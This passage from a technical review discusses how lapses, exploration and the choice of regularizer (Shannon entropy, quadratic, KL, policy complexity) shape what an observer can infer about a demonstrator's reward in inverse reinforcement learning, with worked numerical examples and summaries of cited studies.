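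How strongly people respond to higher stakes also depends on whether more effort improves their accuracy. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reanalysed several published experiments to test the assumption that attention has a fixed limit, which implies that accuracy in such tasks should not change with payment. They rejected the assumption for Dean and Neligh's ball task and for a task of comparing the numbers of seven-sided and nine-sided shapes, where accuracy rose from 63 to 68 percent as the payment rose from 1 to 32 points. When people had to say whether a screen held 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots, accuracy was about 24 percentage points higher in the top quarter of payments than in the bottom quarter. When the same people judged the size of an angle, payment made no detectable difference, perhaps because looking at an angle for longer does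 not improve an estimate the way recounting dots can.

### Lapses and the floor they leave

Other errors persist because the person was not choosing by value at that moment. The standard model mixes softmax with lapses. With probability ε she picks one of the n actions at random, and otherwise she follows softmax:

$$\pi(a)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}.$$

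Raising the stakes reduces only the first source of error. As the stakes grow, the error rate falls towards ε(n − 1)/n but never below it. If 3 percent of choices in the running example are lapses, this limit is 2 percent. The share of choices other than A falls from 43 percent to 14 percent when the stakes quadruple, and to 2.7 percent when they grow tenfold. Lapses also keep the log-odds of A over B from exceeding 4.6, so an observer who leaves them out will estimate any larger difference in value at no more than 4.6 times the temperature.

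Lapses cannot explain the weak response to payment if everyone has the same lapse rate and temperature. To match the errors at 5 and 95 points, about half of all answers would have to be guesses, and the model would then predict 25 percent errors at both middle payments, where Dean and Neligh observed 29 and 28 percent. Lapse rates that differ between people might fit better. When Dean and Neligh compared models for each participant, a model of complete inattention described 29 percent of participants best, but they did not include a model in which a person pays attention only some of the time.

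Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) provide such a model in *Dynamic noise estimation*. They assume that a person switches between an engaged state, in which she follows an ordinary choice rule, and a random state, in which she guesses. Each state tends to persist from one trial to the next. After every choice, the method updates the probability that she is engaged, so a long run of poor choices counts as evidence of a lapse instead of lowering the estimate of how well she chooses when engaged. A constant lapse rate is the special case in which her next state does not depend on her current one.

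Li and colleagues compared the two versions on four published datasets. The score penalises the version with changing noise for its one extra parameter, and a negative difference in scores favours that version.

| Dataset | Participants | Average difference in score | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two sources of reward that change | 48 mice | −8.3 | yes |
| Iowa gambling task, with four decks of cards | 504 people | −2.8 | yes |
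| Learning which key goes with which image | 91 people | −1.4 | no |
| Two-step decision task | 151 people | −3.0 | no |

For the typical participant, the fit improved only slightly, by 0.2 to 1.2 percent of the negative log-likelihood, although a few improved a great deal. Both versions include lapses, so comparing them can test the lapses' timing but not their existence. Response times offer some independent support. In the two datasets that recorded them, the model placed people in the random state more often on unusually fast or slow trials, as one would expect if they were bored or distracted.

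In the gambling and two-step tasks, letting the noise vary raised the estimated inverse temperature, so people appeared more sensitive to value while engaged. Ignoring lapses lowers the estimate. For example, someone who chooses between two options with log-odds of 3 in favor of the better one, but guesses on a tenth of trials, is right 91 percent of the time. Fitting a softmax model without lapses would put her log-odds at 2.3 and her temperature about 30 percent too high.

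### Lapses that respond to reward

Most research on lapses comes from perception experiments, which vary the strength of the evidence but keep the reward fixed. Researchers plot the share of one response against the strength of the stimulus, which gives an S-shaped psychometric curve. If the curve levels off short of 0 and 100 percent, they call the remaining errors lapses. These errors persist even when the evidence is strong, but they might still become rarer as the stakes rise.

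In *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, Zhang (2025) models a person who faces a penalty for letting her choice probabilities change sharply between similar stimuli. The penalty is based on Fisher information, which measures this local sensitivity. Zhang proves that when all stimuli in a range are equally likely and the payoff increases with the stimulus, the person's best response is an S-shaped curve whenever she learns anything. In a symmetric task, higher stakes make the curve steeper and push its ends towards 0 and 100 percent.

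Zhang then simulated choices from the model and fitted them with the usual curve, which includes a separate lapse rate at each end. The estimated lapse rate was 21 percent at the lowest payment and fell to 10, 3 and then 1 percent as the payment doubled three times. The simulated person never chose without regard to value, so the estimated lapses were in fact value-sensitive errors. Only a change in the stakes would have revealed this.

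Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, made such a change with rats. The rats judged whether a stream of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second, and received water for going to the correct side. Across 17 rats, the lapse rates at the two ends of the curve added up to 21 percent with clicks, 17 percent with flashes and 6 percent with both. Clumsy movements should have produced the same rate in all three conditions. Inattention could explain the difference if the combined signal was harder to ignore, so the researchers also paired informative clicks with flashes at an uninformative rate. These trials were as noticeable as those with two informative signals, yet the rats lapsed more on them.

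The experimenters then changed the amount of water given only on the side for fast streams. Three rats received 50% more there, and three others received a third less. Lapses on fast streams fell in the first group and rose in the second, while lapses on slow streams did not change in either. If the rats had been ignoring the stimulus and guessing, a better reward on one side should have shifted their guesses on both kinds of stream. Random slips of movement should have been equally common before and after the change on both kinds of stream.

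Pisupati and colleagues propose that the rats were exploring. An animal that is unsure how much reward each action brings benefits from occasionally testing the one that looks worse. Their model is a softmax rule whose temperature rises with this uncertainty. The difference in value between the two sides cannot exceed the reward, so some errors remain even on the easiest stream, and a larger reward reduces them. On interleaved trials where a light showed which side held the water, the rats chose correctly about 99 percent of the time whatever the reward. True slips of movement therefore account for at most about 1 percent of choices.

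The groups in the reward experiments were small, and people who have read the payment rules have less reason to explore than rats that must discover them. But a demonstrator who is still learning her way around a new city may explore as the rats do. A model that treats her detours as lapses at a fixed rate ignores any evidence they give of how much she values the roads.

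## The same behaviour read under different regularizers

To infer someone's reward from their choices, an observer has to invert the formulas in the earlier sections. The inferred reward depends on the regularizer the observer assumes, and the observer often can't tell from the choices alone whether that assumption is right.

### A reward for every policy

Jeon and colleagues prove that any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for some reward, whichever smooth, strongly convex regularizer the observer assumes. They also give a formula for the reward. Write Ωₐ(π) for the rate at which the penalty rises with the probability of action a. Then the reward is

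$$\hat r(a)=\tau\Bigl[\Omega_a(\pi)-\sum_b\pi(b)\,\Omega_b(\pi)+\Omega(\pi)\Bigr].$$

Suppose the demonstrator with this reward follows some other policy p. Her expected reward minus the penalty is then −τD(p, π), where

$$D(p,\pi)=\Omega(p)-\Omega(\pi)-\sum_a\Omega_a(\pi)\,[p(a)-\pi(a)].$$

D, called a Bregman divergence, measures how far the bowl-shaped penalty at p lies above the flat surface that touches the bowl at π. The bowl lies above that surface everywhere except at π, so D is zero at π and positive for every other policy. The best achievable total is therefore zero, and only π achieves it.

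With many states, the observer applies the formula in each one. The best total is then zero from every state, so where an action leads doesn't matter, and the observer doesn't need a map of the road network.

A good fit in one setting is therefore not evidence for the regularizer. The choice probabilities for three actions contain two free numbers, and so do the rewards once their baseline is fixed, so fitting the rewards leaves no information to test the regularizer.

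Jeon and colleagues tested this on a simulated demonstrator who took four actions 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the time, and their algorithm recovered the reward that the formula gives. For the same choices, the steps in reward from the rarest action to the most common shrink under Shannon entropy (0.69, 0.41 and 0.29), stay equal under the quadratic penalty (0.1 each), and grow under another penalty they tested, based on the exponential function (0.25, 0.29 and 0.33).

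Another of their demonstrators never took two of the four actions. They count the learned reward for those two actions as correct if it matches the formula. But under the quadratic penalty, the formula gives only the upper limit on an unused action's value, so a match confirms that the algorithm works as designed but does not establish the action's true value.

How well a regularizer fits the behaviour becomes informative when the observer can't choose the reward freely. Suppose a driver chooses among routes A, B and C, which take 10, 12 and 14 minutes, and that only time matters, with each extra minute lowering the reward by the same amount. The difference in reward between A and B then equals the difference between B and C. If the driver takes the routes 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, softmax doesn't fit, because it requires the odds of A over B to equal the odds of B over C, and they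 are 2 to 1 and 3 to 1. The quadratic penalty doesn't fit either, because it requires equal differences in probability, and they are 30 and 20 percentage points. A Tsallis penalty of order 1.5 fits almost exactly. A poor fit could still mean that the driver cares about something besides time.

### Three readings of 60, 30 and 10 percent

An observer who does not know the values of A, B and C sees the same choices of 60, 30 and 10 percent and assumes a temperature of 1. Under Shannon entropy, the gap in value between two options is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so A is worth 0.69 more than B, and B is worth 1.10 more than C. Under the quadratic penalty, the gap is the difference between the probabilities, which gives 0.3 and 0.2. Under a KL penalty whose default is also 60, 30 and 10 percent, the observer infers that the demonstrator has no preference among the three.

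An observer who estimates the default policy from the same record of choices is making the KL assumption, so it is less contrived than it may look. A penalty on policy complexity leads to the same conclusion when there is only one situation, because the learned default then equals the policy.

A has the highest reward and C the lowest under both softmax and the quadratic penalty, but the larger gap is between B and C under softmax and between A and B under the quadratic penalty. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant cannot remove this difference, which can change decisions. Suppose an assistant has to choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. If C's reward is set to zero, then under softmax A is worth 1.79 and B is worth 1.10. The coin toss is worth 0.90, so the assistant picks B. Under the quadratic penalty, A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.2. The toss is worth 0.25,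 so the assistant picks the toss.

This limits a result in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*. The paper proves that all rewards that fit the same behaviour under the entropy model give the same answer about how much better one policy is than another, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. An observer could therefore compare policies using the logarithms of the choice probabilities as rewards. If the demonstrator follows the quadratic rule, that method gets the coin toss wrong even when the environment is unchanged.

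If the default is unconstrained, the observer can match the behaviour to any reward by setting π₀(a) proportional to π(a)e^(−r(a)/τ). For example, if the observer believes that A and B are equally good and C is worth 1 more, a default of 64, 32 and 4 percent for A, B and C reproduces the choices exactly.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that one cannot recover both the reward and the behavioural model from a single dataset by preferring the simplest combination of the two. In the example, the simplest combination is arguably a habit of choosing the options 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time that reflects no preferences.

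### Experiments that separate the readings

The three readings fit the original choices perfectly but predict different behaviour when the situation changes. The table's predictions for the KL penalty are based on a default that keeps its proportions when an action disappears and treats two copies of B as one option.

| Change | Softmax | Quadratic penalty | KL, default equal to the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
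| A removed: share of B | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| Rewards doubled: A, B, C | 78%, 20%, 2% | 80%, 20%, 0% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| Rewards quadrupled: A, B, C | 94%, 6%, 0.1% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| Second copy of B added: share of A | 46% | 52.5% | 60% |

Removing A separates the quadratic penalty from the other two. Softmax and this KL model both keep the odds of B over C at 3 to 1, which gives B a probability of 75 percent, so no number of choices between B and C can tell them apart. The quadratic penalty keeps the difference between the two probabilities at 20 percentage points, which gives 60 percent for B and 40 percent for C. About 100 choices between B and C are enough to tell 75 percent from 60 percent with a 5 percent risk of error either way.

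Doubling the rewards separates the KL model from the other two, because a demonstrator without preferences would not change its behaviour. It would also reveal the hidden preference for C in the example above, where C's share would rise from 10 to 23 percent.

Doubling does little to separate softmax from the quadratic penalty, since their predictions differ by only about two percentage points. Quadrupling works better, because a softmax demonstrator would still take B 6 percent of the time and a quadratic one never would. Fifty choices without a B would then be unlikely under softmax. A single B would rule out the quadratic model unless it was a lapse, so removing A is the safer test for this pair.

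A new environment can also test the regularizer. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study demonstrators who share a reward but act in environments with different dynamics, meaning different rules for where actions lead. Write r̂(s, a) for the result of Jeon and colleagues' formula in state s. The true reward must satisfy

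$$\hat r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]-V(s)$$

in each environment, where V is the value of a state there, penalties included. Subtracting one environment's equations from the other's removes the unknown reward and leaves only the state values to find. With three or more actions per state, there are more equations than unknowns. The right regularizer always leaves a solution, but a wrong one usually doesn't.

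Rolland and colleagues' algorithm solves the equations for Shannon entropy by least squares, so it returns a reward even if no reward fits them exactly. An observer should therefore check the size of the remaining error. This check cannot detect a fixed habit, because the term τ ln π₀(a) is the same in both environments and cancels.

Rolland and colleagues also show that whether two environments determine the reward up to a constant depends only on the environments and the discount factors, not on the regularizer. The recovered reward does depend on the regularizer, so assuming the wrong one can give the wrong reward even when the reward is provably identifiable.

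### How far a reward transfers when the model is wrong

Because every model of human behaviour is wrong to some degree, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) had determined how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes faulty. Their 2024 paper also measures how faulty it becomes. To compare two rewards, it removes the parts of each that never affect which of two policies is better, scales what remains to length one, and takes half the distance between the results. The final value is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite order.

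In the example, the softmax and quadratic readings are 0.12 apart, and each is 0.5 from having no preferences. The two readings can be much further apart when mistakes are rare. Suppose a softmax demonstrator at temperature 1 values three actions at 0, −5 and −50. She takes the first 99.3 percent of the time, the second 0.7 percent, and the third almost never. An observer who assumes the quadratic penalty concludes that the second and third are about equally bad, and infers a reward that is 0.46 from the true one.

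Skalse and Abate prove that a softmax or maximum entropy observer is safe only if the demonstrator behaves as the observer's model predicts for a slightly different reward. A wrong temperature meets this condition because it only rescales the reward. A quadratic demonstrator can violate it by never taking some action, since a softmax policy gives every action positive probability under any finite reward.

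Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioural model, including softmax, can guarantee an accurate reward after even a tiny change in the observed policy. For example, if a demonstrator takes A 50.1 percent of the time and B the rest, the observer infers that A is better. At 49.9 percent, the observer infers that B is better, and the distance between the two inferred rewards is 1 on their measure. But a demonstrator this close to indifference loses almost nothing if the observer gets her preference wrong. The measure does not reflect this because it scales every reward to the same length. They acknowledge that their measure is strict and that other measures may allow weaker guarantees.

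Skalse and Abate's result on discount factors has a similar limit. They show that a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. This can happen because adding k[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] to the reward, for any function Φ of the state, has no effect on behaviour when the discount factor is γ. If the true factor is lower by 0.001, the added term is equivalent to an extra reward of 0.001kΦ(s′), which is large if k is large enough. Restricting the size of the rewards considered, as they suggest, excludes the worst cases, but the restriction must still allow the true reward.

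Guarantees look better when researchers measure lost reward instead. Villin and colleagues assume that the demonstrator follows the softmax policy for some reward near her true one, and that this nearby reward is the same in every environment. With enough demonstrations, a program that uses the inferred reward in those environments then loses at most a constant multiple of the reward the demonstrator loses.

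A wrong regularizer generally breaks the assumption that the nearby reward stays the same. If the demonstrator in the example follows the quadratic rule, a softmax observer first infers that B is worth 1.10 more than C. After A disappears, the observer infers a gap of 0.41. No single reward fits both gaps, so the guarantee does not apply.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow a more general mismatch, but their bound multiplies it by a factor that can be very large and depends partly on the regularizer. With three actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a temperature of 1, the factor is about 27 million times as large for Shannon entropy as for the Tsallis penalty of order 0.5. Under Shannon entropy, bad actions are so rare that behaviour contains little information about their values, while the order 0.5 penalty keeps them fairly common. These are worst-case bounds, so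 actual errors may be far smaller. The smaller factor also doesn't justify assuming order 0.5 for people who do not behave that way.

What the observer can infer also depends on the environments, even if the regularizer is right. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a reward transfers to new dynamics in general only if the observer knows it up to a constant. Two different environments can be enough for this when the observer knows the policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a counterexample for finite data, in which actions barely affect which state comes next. Someone who likes a state and someone who dislikes it then behave almost identically, so the observer can infer the exact opposite of the true reward. The inferred reward fits well in both environments but does badly in one where actions have more effect.

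An observer can avoid the risk of choosing the wrong regularizer by assuming only a limit on lost reward, as Kim and colleagues propose, but in this example the observer then can't tell whether A is better than B. Suppose the rewards are non-negative and add up to one, and the demonstrator loses at most 0.2. With C at zero, the softmax reading implies a loss of 0.13 and the quadratic reading a loss of 0.20. The reading with no preferences gives all three options equal rewards and implies no loss, so all three readings remain possible. Rewards of 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C are also possible, since they imply a loss of 0.18, and they rank B above A.

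### The regularizers side by side

An observer who assumes the wrong regularizer may still predict some behaviour correctly. For example, an observer who confuses softmax with a fixed habit can predict choices when options are removed, but not how choices change when the stakes rise. The table compares the four main regularizers at a fixed temperature.

| | Shannon entropy | Quadratic penalty | KL, fixed default | Policy complexity |
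|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Every action | Drops bad actions, state by state | Every action in the default | Drops an action from every state or from none |
| Response to value gaps | Log-odds proportional to the gap | Difference in probability proportional to the gap, until an action drops out | Default log-odds plus a term proportional to the gap | As for KL, with her average behaviour as the default |
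| Removing an action | Odds between the others stay the same | Differences between the others stay the same while they remain in the support | Odds stay the same if the default keeps its proportions | Odds can change, because the habit adjusts |
| Default bias | None | None | Towards a habit the modeller specifies | Towards actions she often takes in other situations |
| Higher stakes | Mistakes become exponentially rarer | Mistakes disappear completely at finite stakes | Mistakes become exponentially rarer, starting from the habit | Mistakes become rarer, and dropped actions can return |
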